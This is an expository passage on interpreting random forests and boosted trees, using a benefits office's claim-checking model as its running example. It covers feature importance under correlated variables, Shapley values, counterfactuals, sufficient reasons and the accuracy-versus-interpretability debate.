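Suppose the office adds the number of months since each claimant last logged in to their online account, which nearly duplicates the time since last contact. The forest classifies 80% of the held-out claims correctly.

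| Shuffled columns (invented example) | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| Contact only | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Login only | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Contact and login together | 0.70 | 0.10 |

If shuffling the missing-payslip column lowers the forest's score by 0.03, the forest depends far less on that column than on how recently a claimant was in touch. A ranking of single variables still puts the payslip above both contact and login, because the losses from shuffling those two separately add up to only 0.02, a fifth of the loss from shuffling them together.

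Duplicated variables lose credit because when one copy is shuffled, the model still gets the same information from the others. If a model relies equally on m copies of a variable, shuffling one copy moves the prediction only 1/m as far as shuffling all of them. Squared error grows with the square of that movement, so shuffling one of two copies shows a quarter of the full loss, and shuffling one of five shows a twenty-fifth. For yes/no decisions the loss can be smaller still, because the decision changes only if the score crosses the cut-off. Retraining the forest without one copy also hides that copy's importance, because the new forest uses the copies that are left.

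Correlation can also push scores up. According to Strobl and colleagues, this happens because trees tend to choose correlated variables for their splits and because ordinary shuffling gives those variables an additional advantage. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports that correlated variables got a larger share of the importance when they were related to the outcome, but no undue share when no variable was. It leaves open whether this is a bias. High scores for the neighbours of a causal gene variant may help a geneticist locate it, but they would mislead someone who wants to know what one more variable adds to the forest.

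Whether correlated variables score too high or too low depends partly on what they contribute. Those that repeat the same information tend to score too low, while those that each have their own effect are more likely to score too high.

### When noise outranks the true variables

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, give an example in which the importance ranking is reversed. They simulated 1,000 cases with five variables. The outcome was the sum of the first two variables plus random noise, and the other three had no effect. The forest chose each split from two randomly selected variables, and the researchers averaged the impurity importance over 1,000 runs.

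The two true variables scored highest when all five variables were uncorrelated and when every pair had a correlation of 0.8. But when the correlation between the two true variables was 0.5 and all other pairs stayed at 0.8, all three noise variables scored above both true ones.

The reversal occurs because each noise variable has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, compared with 0.75 for each true variable. A true variable's covariance with the outcome is 1.5, the sum of 1 from itself and 0.5 from the other true variable. A noise variable's covariance is 1.6, with 0.8 from each true variable. Dividing these by the outcome's standard deviation of 2 gives the correlations. A noise variable is the better single predictor because it correlates strongly with both true variables, so a greedy search tends to choose it near the root, where splits add the most to a variable's importance score.

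The impurity scores correctly identified the variables the forest used, but not the ones that had produced the outcome. To correct this, Fröhlich and colleagues reweight the cases at each split so that the candidate variable is no longer correlated with the others. This consistently improved the importance scores in their simulations. But stronger reweighting reduces the effective number of cases, so better scores come with less accurate predictions.

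### Impossible people

Shuffling the ages in the office's file gives some pensioners an age of 19. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. No training case resembles such records, so the forest has to extrapolate, and the importance score then depends on predictions that nobody will need.

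Hooker and Mentch show how shuffling can make an irrelevant variable look important. They simulated 200 cases with two variables that had a correlation of 0.9, and only the first affected the outcome. Shuffling the second variable gives many cases combinations of values that don't occur in the data. The leaves that cover these combinations extend from areas with data, so they can contain training cases with quite different values of the first variable. The predictions therefore change and the error rises, even though the second variable has no effect on the outcome.

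They found the same problem in a larger simulation with 2,000 cases, ten variables and a linear formula. When all the variables were independent, forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When two had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked that pair above three others with the same effect, and often above a variable whose effect was 20% larger. The linear model kept the correct order because a straight line gives sensible predictions even where there are no data.

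The choice of measure also changed the ranking on real data. Hooker and Mentch grew a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling, but quite unimportant when they grew a new forest after shuffling its column. An analyst who chose variables using the scores from ordinary shuffling might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

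Conditional shuffling avoids most impossible records but needs a model of how the variables depend on each other. Borgonovo and colleagues propose the following steps.

1. Replace each variable's values with the values that would have the same ranks in a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the variable of interest from all the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
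4. Convert the results back to the original units.

The new values stay within the observed range. The researchers prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the variables, after step 1, jointly follow a normal distribution. This assumption is more plausible for ages and incomes than for yes/no fields. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) adds a setting to the forest version that moves the measure closer to or further from ordinary shuffling. An office that uses this version should report the setting along with the scores.

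### A test for unreliable scores

The forest version of conditional shuffling becomes very slow on large data sets, so *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) describes a test of whether the ordinary scores are good enough. The analyst adds a column of random numbers before training, then shuffles each variable in turn. After each shuffle, the program measures how far each altered case lies, on average, from the training cases in the leaves where it ends up. Shuffling the random column cannot create impossible cases, so the distances it produces are the baseline. If shuffling age produces much larger distances, the forest is extrapolating and the score for age is suspect.

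To get a p-value, the program randomly swaps the labels "age" and "baseline" within each case's pair of distances many times and counts how often the average gap is at least as extreme as the real one. A low p-value is a warning, because it means that a gap this extreme would be rare if the two labels were interchangeable.

Foote and Krizanc tried this test on simulated data with eight variables and 500 cases. When two variables were correlated, their p-values were between about 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the six independent variables were well above 0.5. The test also flagged two variables that were uncorrelated but fully dependent, the coordinates of points on a circle. When the data had two groups of three correlated variables, ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent variables last, while conditional shuffling ranked them first. The test gave low p-values to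 the six correlated variables.

At a correlation of 0.25, the results were ambiguous, with p-values mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. The test also fails when there are many variables, because distances between cases then become too similar to compare. In simulations with at most 150 cases, it got steadily worse as the number of variables rose from 10 to 250. An analyst who gets a warning still does not know what the correct score would be.

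### A correction for correlated variables

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, try to recover the importance that variables lose when they nearly duplicate each other. For each variable, their main method removes the other variables that are correlated with it among cases with the same outcome. It then grows two forests on what remains, one with the variable and one without it. The corrected importance is the gain in accuracy from including the variable. A second method first sorts all the variables into separate groups, then removes a whole group at a time.

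In the working example, the forest sorts 210 wheat kernels into three types using seven measurements of each kernel. One measurement, compactness, is calculated from area and perimeter, and its ordinary permutation importance was almost zero. The main method gave compactness a small positive score and substantially raised the scores of area, perimeter and groove length. The grouping method left groove length's score unchanged because it had put that variable in a different group from area and perimeter.

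Unlike ordinary shuffling, the correction measures how much a variable would contribute if its near-duplicates did not exist. In the office's example, a forest without contact and login might be right 70% of the time, and adding either one back might raise that to 79%. Each would then get a corrected importance of 0.09, or 0.18 in total, although the two together contribute only 0.10. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates importance, but consider the error negligible if the remaining variables still predict well. As the office's example shows, though, the double counting can be large when someone adds up or compares the scores.

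The evidence for the correction is also thin. Zhou and colleagues judge the results on real data by whether they seem plausible. For example, they approve when the method raises the importance of age and sex for heart disease, because doctors regard both as risk factors. But a risk factor may not improve a forest's predictions if the forest already uses the patient's test results. A simulation in which the true importance is known, like the one by Fröhlich and colleagues, would be a stronger test.

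### Why no ranking can have everything

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that part of the problem has no solution. They consider three properties of a ranking of variables.

- It is faithful if one variable ranks above another whenever the model's importance score for it is higher.
- It is stable if it stays the same when the office retrains the model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of variables in order, with no ties.

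No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the variables are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and equally good models disagree about which of them matters more. Suppose one forest gives contact a higher score than login, and an equally good forest gives login the higher score. A complete ranking must put one variable above the other, say contact above login. A stable ranking must then keep that order for both forests. But a ranking faithful to the second forest must put login above contact, which is a contradiction. The researchers also checked the proof by computer.

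The argument applies to any measure of importance, so a better measure cannot get around it. But it requires equally good models to disagree, and correlation alone does not guarantee that. Caraker and colleagues trained boosted models with different seeds on breast cancer data. For two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, the models disagreed about which was more important 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and the models disagreed about their order only 2% of the time. In a set of loan records, the order was stable for all three correlated pairs, including one with a correlation of 0.86.

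To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets. They counted a data set as unstable if at least one pair of variables with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20).

| Number of variables | Data sets | Unstable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 | 35% |
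| 20 or more | 43 | 40 | 93% |
| All | 77 | 52 | 68% |

The researchers regard 68% as a lower bound, because 20 models will miss some unstable pairs. But the method can also give too high a figure. A pair that changes order only 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of doing so in at least 3 of 20 models, and a data set with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances for this to happen. A single unstable pair near the bottom of a ranking may also be harmless.

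The survey covered boosted trees, not random forests, and measured importance with Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the variables. Permutation importance may be even less stable. On the breast cancer data, 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance, compared with 41% under Shapley values.

Under the theorem, the office has two options. It can keep the ranking from the forest it uses and accept that a retrained forest may reverse parts of it. This is reasonable for a developer looking for a fault in one model. Or it can average the importance scores of many independently trained models and report a tie wherever the order remains unclear.

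The number of models needed for the average depends on the pair. Let Δ be the average gap between two variables' scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. To keep the chance of the wrong order at 5%, the office needs about

2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models. Caraker and colleagues suggest 25 as a general rule, which is enough if Δ is at least a third of σ. For the two tumour measurements the ratio was only 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. The researchers report that averages of 25 models still changed order 30% of the time and averages of 50 never did. The zero probably reflects the fact that they had only 50 models to draw from.

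The models should also train on different resamples of the past claims, because changing only the seeds leaves out the variation that comes from which claims happened to be in the sample.

### Why boosting favours the variable it chose first

In a random forest, near-duplicate variables get similar importance scores, because a split that narrowly favors one of them in one tree has no effect on the next tree. With scores this close, their order in the ranking can still flip.

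In boosting, each new tree predicts the remainders left by earlier trees, so a first split on contact removes some of the pattern that contact and login share before later trees can use it. If the split removed all of that pattern, login could contribute only the 1 − ρ² of its variance that it does not share with contact, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 19%. Caraker and colleagues conclude that the variable chosen first should have 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, or about 5.3 times at that correlation.

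Their experiments showed a smaller imbalance. At a correlation of 0.9, boosted models used the favoured variable in about 2.0 times as many splits when each tree had one split, 1.3 times as many at depth three, and 1.9 times as many at depth six. The derivation also makes assumptions that do not usually hold in boosting. With a small learning rate, the first tree removes only a fraction of the shared pattern, and it reduces the benefit of another split on contact at least as much as the benefit of a split on login. The formula therefore does not show whether choosing a variable early makes later trees more likely to choose it again.

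In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated a group of five equally important variables with a correlation of 0.9 and changed only the number of trees. In a single boosted model, the leading variable's share of the group's importance rose steadily as they added trees. It stayed flat when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

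They also compared the rankings from 50 repetitions, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when all the rankings are identical. When the correlation between variables was 0.9, one boosted model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, and an average over independently trained models scored 0.977. Correlation between variables cannot explain the whole gap, because the large model was also less stable when the variables were uncorrelated (0.955 compared with 0.973), and its predictions were worse. But the gap more than doubled as the correlation between variables rose from 0 to 0.9. Retraining an ordinary boosted model with new seeds and averaging the importance scores worked as well as the researchers' more elaborate procedure, so an office with a boosted model can use the simpler method.

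### How to report importance

The office can avoid most of these mistakes with a procedure that it fixes before it sees any scores.

1. **Group the related variables.** Caraker and colleagues use a correlation above 0.5 as the criterion. The office should also group variables that come from the same record or that one formula connects, because correlation misses some kinds of dependence.
2. **Shuffle each group as a block.** All the columns in a group should get the same new order, so that each claimant receives another person's complete set of values. This keeps contact and login consistent with each other, although the block may still clash with the rest of the record.
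3. **Repeat everything over seeds and resamples.** The office should grow a new forest each time, on a different sample of past claims, and measure the loss on claims that were not in that sample. The out-of-bag error is unsafe here if the office draws the samples with replacement, because copies of a claim can end up both inside and outside a tree's training data.
4. **Give intervals and allow ties.** To compare two groups, the office should calculate the difference between their scores in every run and look at the range of those differences. If the range includes zero, it should report a tie.
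5. **State the measure.** The report should name the measure, the claims used to calculate it, and the kind of error, since a loss of accuracy and a rise in squared error can give different rankings.

For the office's forest, the result might look like this.

| Group (invented example) | Average loss of accuracy when shuffled | Middle 90% of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and login | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
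| Missing payslip | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Random numbers | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The office could then write: "The forest's accuracy depends most on how recently a claimant was in touch. We do not rank contact above login, because their order changes when we retrain the forest. Missing payslips and age are tied." The random column shows how large a score can be by chance.

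Caraker and colleagues recommend describing the variables in a group as interchangeable. That is fair for prediction, but the law may treat them very differently. Suppose the file contains both nationality and first language, and shuffling nationality alone does not reduce accuracy. The forest may still be sorting people largely by nationality, using first language as a proxy. To measure how much the forest's accuracy depends on the two variables, the office has to shuffle them together. Even then, the drop in accuracy does not show which nationalities get higher scores.

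## Explaining one person's score

Feature importance describes a forest as a whole. It does not explain to a claimant why the office is checking their claim, because a variable that matters for the forest's accuracy may have had no effect on that person's score. With a single tree, the office could read out the path from the root to the leaf. In a forest of 500 trees, each claim follows 500 paths. If each path has eight conditions, a complete account of the score would list 4,000 conditions.

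Many of these conditions concern the same variable at different thresholds. One tree may split on age at 35.5, another at 41, and a third not at all. Merging the conditions into one range per variable doesn't help much. For a 30-year-old who last contacted the office 12 months ago, the tightest thresholds might be 29.5 and 30.5 years for age, and 11.8 and 12.1 months for time since last contact, with equally narrow ranges for every other variable. Everyone inside all these ranges gets the same score, but there may be only one such person. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) calls the decision path unhelpful for models with many trees.

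The office therefore has to summarise the forest, and the available methods leave out different things.

### Shapley values

Suppose the forest gives the 30-year-old a score of 0.40, and the office checks every claim that scores above 0.30. A 50-year-old who was in touch last month, with an otherwise identical file, scores 0.10. Changing only that person's age to 30 would raise the score to 0.20, and changing only the time since last contact to the 30-year-old's long gap would raise it to 0.25.

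The two facts together add 0.30, but each fact's share depends on which one the office adds first. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a fact's average share over all possible orders.

| Order (invented example) | Added by age | Added by the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Age first, then the gap | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The gap first, then age | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.125 | 0.175 |

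For n variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other variables and |S| is the size of the group. The score v(S) uses the claimant's own values for the variables in S and treats the rest as unknown, here by filling in the 50-year-old's values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. With two variables, it is always 1/2.

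The Shapley values add up to the difference between the claimant's score and the starting score. They are also consistent, meaning that if the office changes the model so that a variable adds more to the score whatever the other inputs are, that variable's Shapley value cannot fall. According to Lundberg and colleagues, no other way of dividing a score into one number per variable has both these properties and a third, trivial one. An older shortcut uses only the order of the questions on each path. Lundberg and colleagues found that it gives too little credit to splits near the root, even when a high score requires several equally important conditions at once.

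A Shapley value is easy to misread as the effect of changing one fact. Age has a value of 0.125, but an otherwise identical 50-year-old would score 0.15 lower, at 0.25. The two figures differ because age and the long gap together add 0.05 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley values split this extra amount equally. Lundberg and colleagues offer a version that reports the extra amount separately, which would show 0.10 for age, 0.15 for the gap and 0.05 for the combination.

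### How TreeSHAP computes them

With 30 variables, the formula covers more than a billion groups. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that avoids going through the groups one at a time.

For a given group, the program could send the claim down a tree and follow the claimant's answer at each split on a variable in the group. At other splits, it would follow both branches, weighting each by its share of the training cases. TreeSHAP does this for all groups in a single pass by recording the proportion of groups of each size that reach each leaf. It tracks size because the weights in the formula depend on it. Shapley values add across trees, so the program can process each tree separately and average the results.

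The running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree, and the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 100 leaves each and a depth of 10, that is about 5 million steps. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes a faster exact version.

This speed applies to the averaged score, not to the yes/no outcome. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that Shapley values for a majority vote are much harder to compute. The outcome jumps when the vote crosses the cut-off, so it is not a sum over trees and the program cannot treat each tree separately. The office can therefore quickly calculate how much age added to the score, but not how much it contributed to the decision to check.

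### The comparison population

The 30-year-old's values came from a comparison with one older claimant who had been in touch recently. A comparison with another 30-year-old who was in touch last month gives a different explanation for the same score of 0.40. The starting score is then 0.20, the gap in contact adds 0.20, and age adds nothing because both people are 30.

The office could also compare the claimant with its whole population. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP can do this in two ways, which give different results when variables are correlated. One fills in the unknown values from a reference data set. The other uses the shares of training cases at each split, as described above, and is the default in Lundberg and colleagues' program.

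For example, suppose that of 100 past claimants, 40 were young with a long gap since their last contact, 40 were older with recent contact, 10 were young with recent contact, and 10 were older with a long gap. The forest is a single tree with four leaves, which splits first on either age or contact.

| Calculation (invented example) | Starting score | Age | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against an older claimant with recent contact | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
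| Against a young claimant with recent contact | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Against all 100, with a reference data set | 0.245 | 0.065 | 0.09 |
| Against all 100, along the tree, age at the root | 0.245 | 0.095 | 0.06 |
| Against all 100, along the tree, contact at the root | 0.245 | 0.0425 | 0.1125 |

The trees in the last two rows give every claimant the same score, yet age is the main factor in one and the gap in the other. If the program reaches the split on age first, it follows the young branch, where 80% of past claimants had a long gap, so age gets credit for some of the gap's effect. When the split on contact comes first, the reverse happens. A forest contains trees of both kinds, which partly balances this out, but the result still depends on how the trees happened to grow.

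The reference data set avoids this problem, but it creates combinations that may not exist in reality, as shuffling a column does. No row is the only correct one, because each suits a different question. A claimant who wants to know why they scored higher than other people their age needs the second row. The office should choose the comparison before it calculates any values, and name it in the letter.

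### Counterfactuals

Claimants may care more about what would have spared them the check than about how much each factor contributed to their score. A counterfactual is the smallest change to the file that would alter the outcome. If the 30-year-old had been in contact recently, the score would have been 0.20, below the cut-off, so the office could write, "If you had been in touch in the last few months, we would not be checking your claim."

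*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact search for such changes in a forest. The search uses the fact that the score changes only at thresholds.

1. Collect every threshold that the trees use for a variable, and cut its range into intervals at those points. Two values in the same interval are identical to the forest.
2. Let the program choose one interval per variable, and require that the choices lead to exactly one leaf in every tree.
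3. Require that the leaves together give the desired outcome.
4. Fix whatever the person cannot change, and allow other facts to move in one direction only, such as age upwards.
5. Among all the remaining combinations, find the one with the lowest total cost of change.

The office itself has to set the scale for comparing changes, for example by deciding how many months of contact count as much as €1,000 of savings. A different scale can give a different "smallest" change.

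For forests of 100 trees with at most five levels of splits, the search typically took between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds per person, depending on the data set. Khouna and colleagues say that faster approximate methods can recommend changes more than ten times as large as necessary. They add that some people may be told to make little more than the smallest necessary change, while others are told to make a much larger one than they need.

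A counterfactual, the smallest change that would alter the model's result, can also describe an unrealistic person. Across ten data sets, the share of counterfactuals that resembled real cases ranged from 18% to 96%. Requiring that the counterfactual not look like an outlier raised this share to 100%, and the typical search then took between 9 and 43 seconds.

Even a realistic counterfactual may not help the claimant. If the score would fall below the cut-off only if the claimant were older, the claimant can do nothing about it. If a phone call would lower the score enough, it would do so by resetting the time since last contact, and any error on the form would remain. The counterfactual describes what would change the forest's output, which is not necessarily what would make the claim correct.

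### Counterfactuals that fail under another model

A claimant who follows the office's advice may be scored by a different forest next year. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, tested how often such advice still works after the mildest possible change, retraining on the same data with new random draws. They grew a forest of 100 trees and computed the exact smallest change that would give each of five people the desired outcome. They then grew a second forest and checked whether it gave the same outcome after those changes. They repeated this 40 times on each of eight data sets.

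The share of counterfactuals that still worked ranged from 17% to 92%, and was below half on five of the data sets. The smallest change that works only just reaches the cut-off, where about half of the trees vote each way. If half of all possible trees vote for the better outcome, a new forest will give that outcome only about half the time. The success rate can be even lower, because the search looks for the nearest point where one particular forest happens to give the better outcome.

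Using 400 trees gave essentially the same results, but requiring a larger majority of votes helped. By the binomial distribution, for the advice to have a 90% chance of still holding after the forest is retrained, about 56% of all possible trees must vote for the better outcome if the forest has 100 trees, or about 53% if it has 400. Forel and colleagues applied a stricter requirement of this kind to the votes of the existing forest. This made the advice reliable on seven of the eight data sets, with only slightly larger changes, while the eighth needed an extra safety margin. Requiring the changes to be realistic did not make the advice last.

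Differences between other kinds of models are harder to overcome. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looked for changes that would work under many similarly accurate models at once. In a test of 24 linear models on German credit records, an average of 92.5% of rejected applicants had a change within a fixed budget that would work under a given model. For 64.4% of applicants, such a change existed for each of the 24 models, but it was not always the same one. Only 57.2% had a single change that would work under every model.

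Jabbari tested his method on five small decision trees trained on the COMPAS reoffending data. For 62.5% of people, it found a change that worked for all five trees. The smallest change that worked for one of the trees worked for all five in 43% of cases. Raising the limit on the size of the change fivefold increased the method's success rate only to 78.5%. He did not test forests, which vary less than single trees, so the rates for forests may be better. The limits are also a poor guide to real effort, because they measure distance in standard deviations.

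### Sufficient reasons

A counterfactual shows how the outcome could have been different. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the claimant that guarantees the outcome whatever else is in the file. Every fact in the set is needed for that guarantee. A sufficient reason is closer than the other explanations to what a single tree's path provides.

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) illustrates this with three trees that vote on whether a patient has heart disease. The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. The first tree votes yes because of the blocked arteries and the chest pain. The second votes no. The third splits on circulation first, then votes yes because of the blocked arteries if circulation is good, or because of the chest pain if circulation is poor. Blocked arteries and chest pain therefore guarantee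 two yes votes out of three, whatever the circulation or weight. The third tree's path for this patient includes poor circulation, but the forest's decision does not depend on it.

To find such a set, a program starts with all the facts and tries to drop them one at a time. After each removal, it searches for a possible record that has the remaining facts but gets the other outcome. If it finds one, it puts the dropped fact back.

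Showing that no such record exists is the difficult part. With 30 yes/no variables and five of them fixed, there are about 34 million ways to fill in the rest. Bassan and colleagues prove that this can be checked quickly for a single tree, but that no fast method is likely to exist for forests in general, even if every tree is tiny. Their algorithms take time proportional to m^k for k trees with m leaves each, so reducing the number of trees helps more than shrinking them. With 100 leaves per tree, m^k is a million for three trees and 10^20 for ten.

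These are worst cases, and practical programs are usually much faster. Izza and Marques-Silva translated forests of 100 trees into logical formulas and passed them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. On 29 of 32 data sets, finding a sufficient reason took less than a second on average. Their trees had three to eight levels and voted instead of averaging scores, so a forest of 500 unpruned trees could take much longer.

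One outcome can have several sufficient reasons. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, give the example of Susan, whom a small decision tree classifies as susceptible to a disease. She is over 55 and overweight, and has blood type A. Her age and blood type together are sufficient for that result, and so are her age and weight. A program that drops facts one at a time will find one reason or the other, depending on the order in which it tries them. It may also miss the shortest reason, which is harder to compute than an arbitrary sufficient reason, according to *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021).

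The outcome can change only if at least one fact in each sufficient reason changes. Susan's result could change if she were younger, or if both her weight and her blood type were different, but not if she lost weight and nothing else changed. If the office gives a claimant only one of two sufficient reasons, the claimant may correct a fact in that reason and still face a check because of the other.

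The guarantee also makes sufficient reasons longer than they need to be. It has to hold for every possible combination of facts, including unrealistic ones such as a pensioner aged 19, so the program may keep a fact that is needed only for those unrealistic cases.

### Similar past cases

The office can also show the claimant the past claims behind the score instead of the variables. A forest's score is a weighted average of past outcomes, so the program can list the claims with the largest weights. For the 30-year-old with a score of 0.40, claims with errors carry 40% of the weight and claims without errors carry 60%, so a fair list has to include both kinds.

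The choice of weights affects the score. The original measure of similarity is the share of trees in which two cases land in the same leaf. In the earlier example with three trees, the new claimant shared a leaf with claim A in all three, and with B and C in one each. Scaled to add up to 1, these similarities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Since A and C were faulty and B was clean, these weights give a score of 0.80, compared with the forest's 0.83. The scores differ because the original measure ignores leaf size, while in the forest's score A counted for more in the leaf where it was alone.

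*Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (2024) describes a newer definition that reproduces the forest's predictions exactly. It also notes that a variant that uses only out-of-bag cases leaves out the claims that produced the prediction. According to *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (2023), finding the correct weights for boosted trees that predict yes/no outcomes was still an unsolved problem.

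A short list of similar past claims can seem to cover more of the score than it does. If 200 claims have equal weight, the first five account for 2.5% of the score. The list also does not show which facts made the claims similar. It reveals details about other people unless the office blurs their ages and dates, and blurring them makes the comparison harder to dispute.

However, only this kind of explanation can lead a claimant to a mistake in the training data. Suppose the 29-year-old's claim, which the office wrongly recorded as faulty, has a weight of 0.12. Correcting the mistake lowers the 30-year-old's score from 0.40 to 0.28, below the cut-off, even before the office retrains the forest.

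### Testing reliability

TreeSHAP is exact, so repeating the calculation on the same forest gives the same values. But chance also affects how the forest is trained, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that each variable's contribution often differs between equally good models. Two forests could both give the 30-year-old a score of 0.40, yet TreeSHAP could rank age and the gap differently for each.

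Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a metric for this called the Explanation Reliability Index. The analyst makes a small change that should not matter, recomputes the explanation, and measures how far it has moved. The index is

1 / (1 + average movement),

so it equals 1 if the explanation never changes and approaches 0 as it becomes more erratic. The changes include noise in the inputs, nearly duplicate variables, retraining, and gradual shifts in the data.

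The researchers tested neural networks on brain signals, movement data and electricity demand. When they added noise to the inputs, the Shapley values moved by an average of 0.76 to 0.98, which gives an index of 0.51 to 0.57. These figures are hard to interpret because the movement depends on the distance measure, and the Shapley values for the neural networks were approximations. One reported movement is also −0.29, although movement is defined as a distance, which can't be negative.

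Even a high index has to be paired with a test of whether the explanation matches the model. Sengupta and colleagues show that an explanation that is the same for everybody gets a perfect score. For example, "We check claims that our model rates as risky" would be completely reliable but useless for explaining one person's score.

Lundberg and colleagues ran such tests, comparing TreeSHAP with other methods on 21 measures and three types of model. TreeSHAP outperformed the other methods on kidney disease records and two artificial data sets. In 12 small scenarios, Shapley values also agreed with how people divided the credit. The scenarios used simple models, though, so the results do not show that a claimant would understand the values for a forest with 30 variables.

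The office can run a more direct test by computing the claimant's Shapley values in each of the 100 forests it grew to measure feature importance, using the same comparison population each time. If age ranks above the gap in 55 forests and below it in 45, the letter should not call either the main reason.

### Hiding a variable

Sengupta and colleagues' index covers only accidental changes. An office could also deliberately keep a variable out of its letters while calculating every value correctly. For example, in the table of comparison populations, the value for age falls from 0.125 to 0 if the office compares young claimants only with each other.

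Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose half of the trees use the time since last contact and the other half use the time since last login. The gap's contribution of 0.175 splits into 0.0875 for each, and age becomes the largest contribution at 0.125. If the trees used five near-duplicates equally, each would get 0.035. A letter that lists only the largest contribution would then leave out contact.

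A variable's Shapley value can drop to 0 when a forest uses a stand-in for it. Suppose every foreign claimant has a residence permit number on file and no citizen has one. A forest that splits on the permit field gives every real person the same score as one that splits on nationality, but its Shapley value for nationality is 0. An authority can also choose between sufficient reasons. When two exist, as in Susan's case, it could always present the one less likely to draw a complaint.

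A claimant cannot detect any of this from a letter. An auditor with access to the forest and the data can repeat the calculation with a different comparison population and treat related variables as one. The joint value for contact and login then returns to 0.175, and nationality and the permit field have a single value that shows their full effect. This works only if the auditor knows which variables belong together. A permit number is an obvious stand-in for nationality, but a combination of district, first language and type of housing is a less obvious one.

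### Whether a partial explanation exposes a wrong input

An incomplete explanation can still be useful if it helps the claimant notice a mistake in their file. Suppose the claimant who scored 0.40 is really 50, but a clerk typed the wrong year of birth. With the correct age, the score would be 0.25, so the claimant was checked only because of the typing error.

Shapley values reveal the mistake if the office compares the claimant with an older person, because a 50-year-old would be surprised by a letter that attributes 0.125 to "your young age". If the office compares the claimant with others who are young according to its records, age gets 0 and the letter does not mention it. The counterfactual does not reveal the mistake either. The office has set the program to keep age fixed because nobody can change it, so the letter mentions only the missing contact. A list of similar cases reveals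 the mistake if it includes ages, since the claimant would wonder why all the others are about 30.

Every sufficient reason must include the wrong age, because correcting the age changes the outcome. If the other facts were enough to fix the outcome, correcting the age could not change it. Likewise, if correcting the wrong entries in a file would change the outcome, at least one of them appears in every sufficient reason. So if the claimant confirms every fact in the reason they receive, mistakes elsewhere in the file did not affect the decision.

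This only helps with facts that the claimant can check. They know their age and when they last called, but probably not the average error rate in their district or a risk score from another agency. For the facts they do know, the office could print all 30 inputs, which would reveal the wrong age without any explanation method. An explanation would add which entries are most worth checking. Neither the list nor the explanation would reveal a fact missing from the file, such as a long hospital stay that explains why the claimant had not been in touch for a year.

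## Testing whether a readable model would do as well

The office needs Shapley values, counterfactuals and sufficient reasons only because nobody can read a whole forest. If a model that people can read were just as good at finding faulty claims, the office could use it instead, and the model would be its own explanation. Statisticians have argued since 2001 about how often such a model exists. The office can build both kinds of model and compare them on its own claims, so it does not have to take a side.

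### Breiman's case for accuracy

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction, as quoted in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025).

Breiman put prediction first because accurate predictions are useful and because people also use models to learn how an outcome comes about. They can draw false conclusions from a model that predicts badly. Many statisticians at the time fitted a linear formula, found a statistically significant coefficient, and concluded that the variable mattered, without testing the formula on new cases. Breiman argued that simple formulas usually lose both accuracy and information on medical and financial data.

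He also doubted that a readable model reveals the truth just because people can read it. In his example, two statisticians fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual tests but lead to different conclusions about nature. He called the existence of many equally accurate descriptions the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The office's age rule and contact rule, which tied at 6 mistakes each, are a small example.

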